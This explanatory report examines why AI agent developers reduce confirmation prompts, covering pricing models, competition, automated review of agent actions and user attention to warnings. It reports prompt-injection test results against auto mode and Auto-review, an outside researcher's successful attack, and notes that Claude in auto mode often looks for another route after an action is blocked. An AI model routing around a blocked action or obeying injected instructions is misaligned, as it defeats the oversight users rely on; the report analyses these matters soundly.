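Developers of coding agents report large reductions in interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues write that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often under automated review than under manual approval. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because the first counts approval requests and the second measures working time, which a question or a finished task might also interrupt.

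Neither number measures output. Anthropic comes closer by reporting that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. At that point, people used auto mode because they or their employer had chosen it, so the difference may partly reflect who chose it. If auto mode caused the difference, that would be a strong reason to remove prompts.

Suppose one group of programmers ships ten pull requests a month and another ships eight. The first group works on long tasks with good automated tests and hates interruptions, so it switches to auto mode. The second works on a payment system, where people want to check every command, so it stays with manual approval. After the switch, the first group still ships 25% more than the second, but auto mode didn't cause that gap, because it was the same size before.

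Anthropic does not say in its announcement whom it compared, over what period, or whether it adjusted for earlier output. Unal and Park faced the same problem with one-click shoppers and at least matched them on past behaviour. Pull requests are also a loose measure, since a programmer can split one piece of work into several, and the count does not show whether anyone needed the code.

Anthropic could get a much better estimate by randomly assigning new users to one of the two modes. It could also compare the output of users who were moved to auto mode when the default changed in August, just before and after the switch. That comparison would remove most of the self-selection, although a new model or feature released in the same weeks could still distort the result.

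Even a sound estimate would describe programmers at business customers, who may send an agent hundreds of commands a day. Several of them run sessions in parallel. A consumer who books two trips a year has no queue of tasks for an agent to finish overnight. The estimate also measures the customer's output, and Anthropic earns money from that only if those customers renew, buy more or recommend the product.

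### When one more prompt pays

A confirmation prompt before an action, such as paying for a flight, costs the company money when users abandon the task because of it. If the company earns a margin *m* on each completed task and a share *a* of users abandon the task because of the prompt, the average cost is *a·m* per task.

Let p be the chance that the action is harmful and H the cost of the harm. Without a prompt, the expected harm is p·H per task. If a user abandons the task, the harmful action does not happen. The remaining share of users, 1 − a, answer the prompt and catch a share d of harmful actions. Together, this prevents a share a + (1 − a)·d of the harm, which equals a + d − a·d. The company gains only from harm that it would have had to pay for, a share s that depends on liability law, contracts and refund policies. So the prompt pays if

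s·p·H·(a + d − a·d) > a·m

This assumes users are equally likely to abandon the task whether or not the action is harmful. It also leaves out the margin the company may lose when a user refuses a harmful action and abandons the task, but that margin is about a tenth of a cent in the example that follows.

As an invented example, suppose the margin is $2 per task, 3% of users abandon the task at the prompt, and one action in a thousand causes $300 of harm. The prompt then costs the company $0.06 per task. The table shows the benefit when d is 60%, which is also invented, and when it is 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers caught in an experiment by Anthropic.

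| Harmful actions caught (d) | Harm the company bears (s) | Benefit to the company | Cost to the company | Does the prompt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | $0.18 | $0.06 | Yes |
| 60% | 20% | $0.04 | $0.06 | No |
| 13.6% | 100% | $0.05 | $0.06 | No |
| 13.6% | 20% | $0.01 | $0.06 | No |

With attentive users, the prompt prevents about 18 cents of harm per task, whoever bears the loss. A company that bears only a fifth of the harm would save money by removing the prompt, because most of the additional harm would fall on other people. Keeping the prompt would save the company money only if it bore at least about a third of the harm. With inattentive users, even a company that bore all of the harm would save money by keeping the prompt only if the harm exceeded about $370 per incident.

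The result depends heavily on the abandonment rate, a, for which there is no good estimate. At the 8% rate from British card payments, the cost rises to $0.16 per task. In that case, even a company that bears all the harm and has attentive users gains only about three cents.

The case for prompts also weakens as agents improve. If p is 5%, the rate of serious errors in OpenAI's early test, and the other numbers are unchanged, a company that bears a fifth of the harm would gain $1.84 from a prompt that costs it six cents. That company would want to drop the prompt once fewer than about one task in 600 went wrong. A company that bears all of the harm would keep it until the rate fell below about one in 3,000. Between those two rates, the first company would drop a prompt that still prevents more harm than it costs in margin.

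When merchants added friction to card payments by adopting 3-D Secure in its early years, the cost of fraudulent payments passed from them to the customer's bank. Ardizzi notes that adoption was still much slower than expected. Many merchants presumably feared losing more in sales than they would save on fraud, though set-up costs could also have put them off.

Some programmers who praise auto mode weigh stops in much the same way. Among the people Vorwerck interviewed, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking each command when he works on live infrastructure, where a mistake could be catastrophic. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both accept the delay because H is large, or at least hard to undo.

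### Several prompts in one task

Losses from prompts compound. If 3% of the remaining users leave at each of five prompts, about 86% (0.97 to the fifth power) reach the end. The company loses about 14% of tasks, or an average of $0.28 per task begun. At the same rate, it would lose about 28% of trip tasks that included all eleven of the prompts described earlier.

Those percentages hold only if each prompt drives away the same share of users, but someone who has already answered four may be determined to finish. Timing matters too, since five prompts within a minute interrupt the user once, while five spread over an afternoon require the user to come back five times. The benefits do not simply add up either, because a second prompt about the same payment can catch only what the first one missed, and users may read it less carefully. But a prompt before a payment and another before a message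 to the hotel address separate risks, so the company has to weigh each one's benefit against the users it drives away.

### Costs and benefits outside the formula

The formula covers only the company's gains and losses, but users also lose something when a task ends early. If a completed booking is worth $5 to the traveller, on top of the company's $2, a prompt that makes 3% of users abandon the task destroys $0.21 of value per task, more than the $0.18 of harm it prevents. A company that had to pay for all harm would keep this prompt even though users and company together would be better off without it. Users also spend time on the prompts they answer. At $20 an hour, ten seconds costs between five and six cents, about as much as the company loses in margin. But a traveller who stops because the prompt revealed an unwelcome fee has lost nothing.

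Concern for its reputation gives the company a reason to add prompts. Suppose a regular user brings in $100 of margin a year and leaves after a serious error. The company then loses that $100 on top of its share of the harm. If its share is a fifth of $300, the total cost of each incident rises from $60 to $160, and the benefit of the prompt rises from about $0.04 to $0.10 per task. That benefit now exceeds the prompt's cost, without any change in the law. A widely reported incident could cost far more, because users who were never harmed might also leave.

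But prompts can also drive regular users away. If one prompt in a thousand annoys a regular user enough to quit, each prompt costs the company another ten cents on average, and the advantage disappears. A short test would probably miss this. The company would see abandoned tasks within a day, but it might take months to notice users who slowly stop delegating errands or who leave after a bad booking.

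## How does the way agents are priced change the incentive?

The margin a company loses when a user abandons a task depends on what it charges for. Intercom, which makes customer service software, uses three pricing models, all listed on its page *Get the #1 AI Agent with any helpdesk*. Copilot, an assistant for support staff, costs $35 per user per month. Extra work by Operator, an agent that helps run a support system (unrelated to OpenAI's Operator), costs $0.01 per credit. Fin, an agent that deals with customers directly, costs $0.99 per outcome. If each asked a question that nobody answered, Intercom would lose nothing on Copilot that month, perhaps a few cents on Operator, and $0.99 on Fin.

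No published study appears to compare how often agents ask users for confirmation under different pricing models. Companies document their prices and billing rules, but the effect of those rules on the number of confirmation requests has to be inferred.

### Subscriptions and charges for computing

Under a flat subscription, pausing for confirmation costs the company almost nothing at first, because the user has already paid and a waiting agent uses almost no computing. If the user abandons the task, the company saves money. It loses money only later, if users find the agent tiresome and cancel, or never need a plan with a higher usage limit. A company that considered only this month's costs would therefore have its agent ask often. It would also rather ask the user than have a second model check each action, because it would have to pay to run the model but not for the user's attention.

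A company that charges for computing earns more the longer its agent runs. In its changelog for Claude Code, Anthropic lists its model Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $20 per million written. An agent that writes 500,000 tokens overnight brings in $10 for the writing alone, while one that stops at a confirmation prompt soon after the user goes to bed brings in very little. The company also earns money from the agent's mistakes, since the customer pays for the tokens used to make and fix them.

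A slow answer to a confirmation prompt can also raise the customer's bill. Anthropic keeps the conversation in a temporary cache, and Opus 5.5 can reread it from there for $0.20 per million tokens, or four cents for a 200,000-token conversation. If the user answers after the cache has expired, rereading that conversation costs about 80 cents at the normal price. In October, Anthropic added automatic summaries of long idle conversations to its VS Code extension and desktop app, which should limit this cost. Even so, customers who pay by the token have their own reason to want fewer prompts.

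Claude Code allows a rough comparison because Anthropic sells it both by subscription and by the token. Anthropic made automated review the default for subscribers first, saying that it wanted to give administrators elsewhere time to review the change. A company that mainly wanted to sell more tokens would have started with the customers who pay by the token. Both groups ended up with the same default, so in this one case the pricing model made little lasting difference.

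### Payment for each outcome

Outcome-based pricing makes the link between a question and lost revenue much more direct. Intercom's *Fin pricing* sets out when a business pays for a conversation between Fin and one of its customers:

| How the conversation ends | Charge to the business |
|---|---|
| Fin answers and the customer confirms that this helped | $0.99 |
| Fin answers and the customer leaves without asking for more help | $0.99, deducted if the customer returns to the conversation for help |
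| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | Nothing |
| The customer asks for a person | Nothing |
| Fin fails to complete a procedure | Nothing |
| Fin completes a procedure that the business set up to end with a person | $0.99 |

Intercom earns $0.99 if a customer stops replying after Fin gives an answer, but nothing if the customer stops replying after Fin asks a question. As an example with invented figures, suppose a customer with two open orders asks Fin to cancel "my order". If Fin asks which one, and 10% of customers in this situation never reply, Intercom loses an average of 9.9 cents. If Fin guesses and is wrong 20% of the time, Intercom loses the fee only when the customer returns to the same conversation and asks for a person. Asking therefore earns Intercom more only if over half of the customers with a wrongly cancelled order do that. Some will phone the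 shop or give up instead, and Intercom will still earn the fee.

The deduction and the rule that failed procedures are free both give Intercom a reason to be careful, but the amount at stake is always $0.99. If Fin cancels a $300 order by mistake, Intercom loses no more under these billing rules than if Fin had given the wrong opening hours.

Intercom's rules let it charge for some handovers to a person, which a simple payment for finishing would not. If a business's procedure requires an employee to approve every refund, Intercom still gets its fee. Intercom also advises businesses to set rules that pass frustrated customers to a person, although it earns nothing from those handovers. The pricing therefore discourages unplanned handovers in particular, including those in cases that nobody foresaw when writing the procedure.

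Intercom's prices for sales work are more lopsided. Fin can question prospective buyers and decide whether they meet the business's criteria. Intercom charges $9.99 if they do and $0.99 if they don't, so it earns $9 less if an extra question reveals a poor match. But the business sets the criteria, and its sales staff would soon notice if many leads were unsuitable.

Charging per conversation would remove the penalty for handing a conversation to a person. Decagon, an Intercom competitor, offers both this pricing and a charge only for issues resolved without a person, according to Sacra's investor research piece *Outcome-based support pricing threatens Intercom*. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive argues that per-conversation pricing turns every sales discussion into one about how low the price could go. He says that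 outcome-based pricing ties Intercom's revenue to its users' success, and that users can check for themselves what Fin resolved.

That argument is fairly strong for a business that can review thousands of conversations, but the order Fin cancelled belonged to a customer, not the business. Consumers mostly encounter this pricing model indirectly, when they write to a shop that uses such an agent. Someone who paid $0.99 for each completed errand would be both buyer and user, and would at least know whether the hotel was the right one, but would have far fewer errands from which to judge the agent.

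### Commissions and advertising

A commission also pays only for completed tasks, and it grows with the purchase price. OpenAI tried commissions with Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside a ChatGPT conversation. At the September launch, Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) reported that OpenAI would take a small fee from the merchant on each purchase. *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the fee for Shopify merchants was 4% from late January 2026.

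At that rate, a €600 trip to Lisbon would earn the company €24. A final prompt that made 3% of users abandon the booking would cost it 72 cents per task, about twelve times as much as in the earlier example with a $2 margin. If the company had to return its commission on cancelled bookings, it would also lose €24 each time a traveller cancelled a wrong one. To make up for the lost sales, the prompt would have to prevent about as many cancellations as it caused abandoned bookings. If the agent booked the wrong trip less than 3% of the time, the company would therefore still earn more commission without the prompt.

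OpenAI gave up Instant Checkout after about six months, so the 4% fee is no longer current. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* reports that only about 12 Shopify merchants ever went live, and that purchases now go through the apps of companies such as Expedia and Target. The fee may have put merchants off. TBPN Digest's *ChatGPT launches 4% checkout fee and $60 CPM ads* (2026) reports that it came to about 7% with payment processing, while some merchants keep only 3% to 8% of their sales as profit. OpenAI also found that people researched products in ChatGPT without buying them there, according to TechRound.

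The case shows that a company can have a strong financial interest in a short checkout and still fail to get people to use it. It provides no evidence that the commission made OpenAI remove confirmations. When OpenAI withdrew the feature, it moved shoppers to a longer checkout.

Advertising is the only one of these models that might reward extra stops. TBPN Digest reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was aiming for $60 per thousand ad views, or six cents per view. This is a second-hand report of a target, so actual prices may differ. Early advertisers received only counts of views and clicks, so OpenAI could earn money whether or not anyone bought anything. An agent that works in the background while the user is away has nobody to show an ad to. If companies put ads beside an agent's work, they would gain from bringing the user back to the screen.

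The pauses where a company could sell ads would not necessarily be the ones that prevent harm. A sponsored hotel could easily be added when the agent asks which of three hotels the traveller prefers, but a warning before the agent deletes a folder has no obvious place for an ad. At 4%, a completed $100 purchase was worth as much as about 67 ad views, so a company with both sources of income would still have had good reason to get the user to the checkout quickly.

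### When the safety check costs extra

Automated review uses extra computing because each check sends part of the conversation to the reviewing model, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the checks might have "a small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency". At first, the extra tokens counted toward the customer's usage.

This gave customers a financial reason to choose bypass mode, which uses no tokens for checking and takes none of the user's time. Manual approval also uses no tokens for checking but takes the user's time.

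Suppose each check costs one cent, an agent triggers 300 checks a day, and one command in 10,000 would do $200 of damage. If the reviewer catches 89% of such commands, its rate in Anthropic's own test, each check prevents about 1.8 cents of expected damage and is worth its price. But the programmer pays $3 every day, while a harmful command comes up only about once a month, so on most days bypass mode appears to save money.

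In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a Codex user noticed that automated review accounted for far more activity than the models the team had selected, and asked whether it counted against paid usage. Another user replied that anyone who found it too expensive could switch it off and approve actions manually, or loosen their policies. Looser policies would save tokens by leaving more actions unchecked. This is a single exchange with no official answer on billing, so it can't show how many people switched off review or loosened their policies to save money.

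On 7 August 2026, a week before auto mode became the default for subscribers, Anthropic made the check free for Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. On 19 September, it did the same for most other customers by running the check on the server as part of the session's normal requests.

Some customers may still have to pay for the check that lets them avoid prompts. If the server cannot do the check, Claude Code may fall back to separate requests, which count toward usage on Enterprise and token-billed accounts. Since 23 September, the VS Code and JetBrains versions have asked the user whether to continue despite the cost when this happens.

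It is less clear whether Anthropic also waived the extra usage for Claude in Chrome. At the end of August, three weeks after the first waiver, which covered only Claude Code, Anthropic still told users of the browser agent that auto mode "consumes more of your usage limit than the other modes". By late November, the Chrome side panel ran as a Cowork session on all paid plans, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* gave advice on usage limits without mentioning extra usage for auto mode. Anthropic may have waived it or left it out of the guide, so the end of August is the last date for which the extra usage is certain. While it applied, subscribers who were close to their limit had a reason to choose "Skip all approvals" in a browser, where the agent reads pages written by strangers.

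Anthropic gave no reason for the waiver in its August announcement, and the known facts fit three possible motives. The company may have wanted to draw people away from bypass mode, or found it hard to justify charging for a default that users had not chosen. It may also expect to earn more from customers whose agents run longer.

A free check is also more attractive than manual approval, which still takes the user's time. Waiving the charge therefore gives users who bypass approval a reason to accept a check, and it also encourages careful users to stop approving actions themselves.

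It also means Anthropic now pays for each check and could save money by checking less. So far, it appears to be checking more. On 23 September, four days after the second step, Anthropic extended the server's review to read-only commands and commands inside the sandbox, according to its changelog.

### Is unattended work a premium feature?

Anthropic sells Cowork as an agent that can work unattended, inviting users in its guide to "describe an outcome, step away, and come back to finished work". Tasks continue on Anthropic's servers after the user closes the laptop, and users can schedule them in advance. Cowork requires a paid subscription, but Pro, the cheapest individual plan, is enough. Anthropic therefore uses unattended work mainly to distinguish paid plans from the free one.

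Customers on more expensive plans got some of these features earlier. Auto mode in Claude Code started on the Team plan and later reached Max, according to the third-party guide *Claude Code Auto Mode*. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) reports that it came to Pro in late May, and Anthropic made it generally available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. The newer Chrome side panel followed a similar order. Anthropic may have used early access to sell the higher plans. It may also have wanted to test an expensive new feature on fewer people first, and on a Team plan an administrator could supervise the trial.

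On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, new tasks outside the Chrome side panel still start with manual approval, while auto mode is becoming the default on Team, according to *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. This does not fit the idea that customers pay more to be asked less. Large organisations may want more confirmations because they have more to lose from a mistake, and because an administrator rather than the user decides.

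A company that charges a flat fee could still gain from removing confirmation prompts if its plans have usage limits. Multi-step tasks use more of the allowance than quick questions, and an agent that doesn't wait for answers uses it up sooner, so some subscribers will buy a larger plan. For people who often reach their limit, Anthropic's Cowork guide suggests grouping related work into one task and telling Claude when a quick answer will do, but it doesn't suggest upgrading.

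## Does competition push developers to ask less?

A company loses revenue, whatever it charges, when a customer leaves for a rival whose agent asks for confirmation less often. Competition has probably helped spread automated review, since several developers of coding agents released it within months of one another. It is less clear that competition determines the default settings. Developers with similar features have chosen different defaults, and they also advertise safety and sell extra controls to businesses.

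### How competition could remove prompts

The argument assumes that buyers notice interruptions at once, rarely observe how safe an agent is, and can easily switch to another. If all three assumptions hold, a company that keeps its confirmation prompts loses users to one that drops them, even if both companies would be better off keeping the prompts.

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 customers worth $100 a year, and confirmation prompts save each company $3,000 a year in refunds and complaints, after subtracting the cost of abandoned tasks. (These figures are invented.) Without a rival, either company would keep its prompts. But if one drops them and 50 customers switch to it, it gains $5,000 and gives up only $3,000. The other company can win those customers back by dropping its own prompts. Both then have the customers they started with and are $3,000 a year worse off. If fewer than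 30 customers would switch, neither company would gain by dropping its prompts first.

The idea that hidden quality can ruin a market comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which takes used cars as its example. In its numerical example, owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from zero upwards, and buyers value each car at 1.5 times what its owner does. Every car could therefore be sold at a price that benefits both sides, but buyers can't tell the cars apart. If they offer $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers lower their offer. The same thing happens at every lower price until nobody sells a car.

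People choosing an agent have a problem similar to that of used-car buyers. They can count the agent's prompts in the first hour, but they can't see the harm those prompts would prevent over a year. Deciding to sell a car doesn't change its quality, whereas a careful developer can stay in the market by becoming less careful and removing prompts in the next update.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each decides how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, but skipping them makes a disaster more likely if that team wins. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks contributes more to winning than skill does. By analogy, the pressure to drop confirmation prompts should be weaker if customers mainly choose the agent with the better model.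 The race in the paper has a single prize and no second chance, whereas a company that loses users over its default can change it the following month.

### Do buyers notice, and do they leave?

The first premise has good support, at least for people who use agents often. Trębacz and colleagues write that Codex's restrictions frustrate users. Users of OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on their own devices, also complained when its maintainers tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Neither source gives the number of people who left.

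The second premise also holds for most individual users, because serious errors are rare. If one agent makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and another in 2 of every 1,000, about 90% of the first agent's users and 82% of the second's will see none in their first 100 tasks. Most people would have no reason to think the second agent was twice as dangerous.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described judging an agent in this way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*, he had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer but gave in after two hours because "the agent seems to really do reasonable things". Two hours is long enough to find the prompts annoying but far too short to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand tasks. Altman himself worried that failures might be catastrophic but were so rare that people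 would slide into giving agents too much control and hoping for the best.

Altman's story is a single anecdote, but he has better access to Codex's error data than any customer. It supports the premise about hidden risk more than the argument about rivals, because he blamed the power and convenience of agents, and the looser setting that tempted him was in his own company's product.

Switching is probably easiest for programmers, who can install a second coding agent and point it at the same folder. It is harder with a personal assistant that has learned the user's habits. OpenAI launched its assistant, dots, on 29 September 2026. A dot takes on continuing responsibilities, such as watching for cheaper internet deals, and remembers how its user likes to work. With approval, it can also fill in saved logins and pay with a stored card, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in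 ChatGPT*. A user who switched to another assistant would have to set all of this up again. Companies selling such assistants should therefore feel the most pressure to ask for confirmation less often while they are recruiting users, and less pressure once those users have settled in.

Many frustrated users can change the permission mode instead of leaving. Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. When users bypass checks, the developer keeps the customer and the revenue, but the prompts no longer provide any protection. A developer that cared only about safety might therefore cut prompts even if it had no rivals.

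### Similar features, different defaults

Developers of coding agents watch one another. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*, reported OpenAI's February 2026 release of a Codex desktop app as part of a growing contest with Claude Code. Anthropic released auto mode in March, and OpenAI followed with Auto-review about a month later. In October, GitHub made a similar feature, assisted permissions, generally available for its Copilot coding agent (GitHub, 2026).

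The short gap between Anthropic's release and OpenAI's is weak evidence of copying. OpenAI tested its reviewer on internal sessions from March, so it may have started work before Anthropic's release. Both companies had also found users writing rules that let almost any command run, so they could have reached the same solution independently.

In late October, GitHub's users still had to select assisted permissions themselves, although rivals should have matched Anthropic's August change if competition determined the defaults. GitHub's feature also asks for confirmation in more cases than Anthropic's does. It lets an action proceed if a model classifies it as clearly safe and refers everything else to the user, whereas Claude in auto mode often responds to a blocked action by looking for another route without involving the user. Codex's Auto-review was off by default when Michael and Roesner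 tested it, but that was before Anthropic's change.

OpenAI presents fewer questions as a selling point for consumers. Its December announcement listed as an improvement that dots were "less likely to ask for permission you've already given". OpenAI also described approval of every purchase as an attraction. Authorising a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature for dots, takes more effort than tapping "approve". The user sees the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026).

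Not all consumer journalists want agents to ask fewer questions. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* advises users to add their own approval rules. One requires the dot to show the full cost and get explicit approval before it buys anything, starts a free trial or takes out a subscription. Another forbids it to send an email until the user has approved the exact wording and recipients. This is advice, not a rating, but it suggests that a product could also lose favour by asking too little about money or messages.

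### What OpenClaw's popularity shows

OpenClaw spread quickly with very loose settings. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 15 February, according to Willison (2026), it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which are public bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Star History Monthly Feb 2026* (Adela, 2026) reported that OpenClaw's website drew two million visitors in a week. By 26 August, the project had about 388,000 stars, and people had made 81,000 copies of its code on GitHub.

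In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* listed "YOLO" (you only live once), a bypass mode, as the default for commands on the user's computer.

GitHub stars don't measure use, and OpenClaw had other attractions. It was open source and worked through messaging apps that people already had. Its popularity shows that the lack of confirmation prompts did not deter many people, but it doesn't show that the lack of prompts attracted them.

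It also complicates the case for commercial pressure, because someone who starts a weekend project has no commissions to lose when a user abandons a task. Steinberger described struggling to balance convenience for users with a safe enough default. User demand alone may therefore produce a loose default. Commercial developers did take notice, though. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation sponsored by OpenAI would take over the project.

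OpenClaw has since become more cautious in some respects. By July, according to a later version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, it denied by default any command that needed approval when there was no way to ask anyone. The project has also built an automated review, which can allow one low-risk command at a time and refers doubtful ones to a person. OpenClaw's *Safer than YOLO auto mode for exec approvals* recommends this mode for businesses but adds, "We are not forcing that switch yet."

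Automated review removes prompts for a Claude Code user who switches from Manual mode, but it adds a check for an OpenClaw user who had none. Competition to ask less would explain the removed prompts but not the added check.

### Competing on safety claims

Developers try to use advertising and tests to show safety that users can't otherwise see. OpenAI's launch page for dots, *Introducing dots*, has a section on permissions and reviewing actions that promises users they are always in control. But such claims are easy to make. In February, Kris Marszalek, who had bought the web address ai.com for $70 million, advertised a secure version of OpenClaw for people without technical skills. Willison found that visitors to ai.com could only reserve a username.

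A test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, is more informative. Anthropic published the results when it announced auto mode as the default. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. In real use, each successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand.

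| Agent and permission mode | Attacks that succeeded | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160, if this covers the same three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The 0% attack success rate is weak evidence of how well auto mode works as a reviewer. Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without it, so it had only about two successful attacks left to prevent. Auto-review had many more to prevent, and it cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69%. The difference between 0% and 5.83% therefore comes mostly from the underlying models.

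Anthropic had an interest in the result and paid for the test, but some choices in the test's design were fair to OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at a lower one. Trajectory Labs had also refined the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model, rather than against an OpenAI model.

The test covered Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July. OpenAI updated Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledged that the update could change the results. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' own Chrome extensions. It also did not cover honest mistakes or overreach. The results therefore provide little evidence about the product a consumer would use to book a flight.

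Even for prompt injection, where none of the 720 attempts succeeded, the risk may not be zero. If the attempts were all independent, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. But ten runs of one attack tend to end the same way, and if each scenario counts only once, the limit rises to about 4%.

Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection result. Less than three weeks later, he reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on auto mode with Opus 5.

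These figures are compatible because Rehberger was looking for one attack that worked, while Trajectory Labs ran a fixed set. But a customer who read both still wouldn't know how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. Published tests can weaken the premise that buyers don't observe safety, but so far they have weakened it only slightly.

### Business customers and fixed limits

Large businesses can judge safety better than individuals, because they often employ security staff who test products and negotiate terms. Developers offer them more control. Anthropic delayed making automated review the default for Enterprise customers, and administrators can turn it off for the whole organisation. GitHub lets administrators block the mode that allows everything while keeping assisted permissions, which they can disable separately.

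Such controls don't always lead to more prompts. Garner Health used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. OpenAI enables dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, but this setting only determines whether employees can use a dot, not how often it asks for confirmation.

Some limits have survived even though they may drive customers away. Competition alone does not explain why Anthropic did not let Claude in Chrome make purchases, or why it banned permanent deletions over the summer.

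In late October, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In one example, about a business trip to London, the agent must first propose limits, such as a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to finish the job. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the agent may not exceed these limits even if doing so would benefit the user. In another example, the user has authorised the agent to pay a supplier's recurring bills below $5,000 without asking. These rules remove repeated questions but keep the limits the user agreed to. They describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave and are not evidence of how they do behave.

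### Other reasons to ask less

Better models, rather than competition, could explain part of the trend. When Anthropic released auto mode in March, it worked only with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic gives Claude Code new 'auto mode'*. Auto mode still excludes older models such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. If Anthropic only wanted to match or beat its rivals on convenience, it would have had a reason to include them. The low rate of successful attacks in bypass mode also suggests that Anthropic's newer models need less protection against prompt injection than OpenAI's did in July.

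User demand is harder to separate from competition, because one way users express demand is by choosing a rival's product. But they can also complain or change a setting, as users of OpenClaw and Codex did.

Anthropic gives a third reason, which is that people catch few dangerous commands when they review prompts. If so, removing the prompts gave up little protection. This explains the change in Claude Code fairly well, but not why Anthropic's newer Chrome panel had no plan to approve. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual prompts, according to Anthropic's own data, so if the company had wanted to keep only the confirmations that work, it would probably have kept plan approval.

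Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

- **Customer movement.** If competition drives the change, some Codex users who answered many prompts should have moved to Claude Code after 14 August, and more of them than of those who already used Auto-review. Payment records or a panel survey could show this, although any new model released around the same time would have to be taken into account.
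- **An experiment.** A company could randomly give new users more or fewer prompts and record who cancels, who changes mode and who subscribes to a rival. If users mostly change mode, the threat from rivals is smaller than the argument assumes.
- **The prompts that disappear.** A company that removes prompts because they protect poorly should start with those that catch the fewest errors. One that fears losing users should start with the most annoying, even if they catch errors. The company's logs would show which it did.
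- **Older models.** If better models are the reason, a company should keep its prompts for the models that need them, even when a rival drops its own.

Internal documents from the weeks before a company changed a default might settle the question faster than any of these, if they recorded which risks and rivals it discussed.

### Defaults after the incidents of 2026

The two largest sellers expanded agents that ask users for confirmation less often, despite agent incidents in the summer of 2026 and calls in September for slower AI development. Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots, previously available on more expensive plans, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers at no extra cost (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

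OpenAI did add a strong confirmation in November when it introduced Wallet, which uses a face or fingerprint scan. The incidents may have influenced that decision, but Wallet would probably have needed such a check anyway because OpenAI built it with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Anthropic can also reverse course quickly by temporarily turning off auto mode from its own servers. New Claude Code sessions that would have used auto mode then start in Manual mode.

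## Do people read the prompts they are shown?

A confirmation prompt protects the user only if the user reads it. Most people heed a warning that appears rarely and is usually right. They give much less attention to prompts that appear dozens of times a day and almost always concern something harmless, such as the permission prompts in coding agents. In an experiment by Anthropic, testers approved about six out of seven dangerous commands. Nobody appears to have published a similar test with people who use agents to shop or book travel, so the best evidence about them comes from older research on browsers, phones and Windows.

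### Browser warnings in ordinary use

In most early laboratory studies of browser warnings, more than half of the participants clicked past a warning about an insecure connection. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, instead recorded how people at home and at work responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, using data from people who had agreed to share it. Felt worked at Google, and Akhawe built the Firefox part of the study as an intern at Mozilla.

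| Type of warning | Firefox users who clicked past it | Chrome users who clicked past it |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of the six warnings most of the time; the exception was Chrome's SSL warning. An SSL warning can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often it only means that the site's owner has set up the server badly. Warnings about harmful software and phishing were almost always correct.

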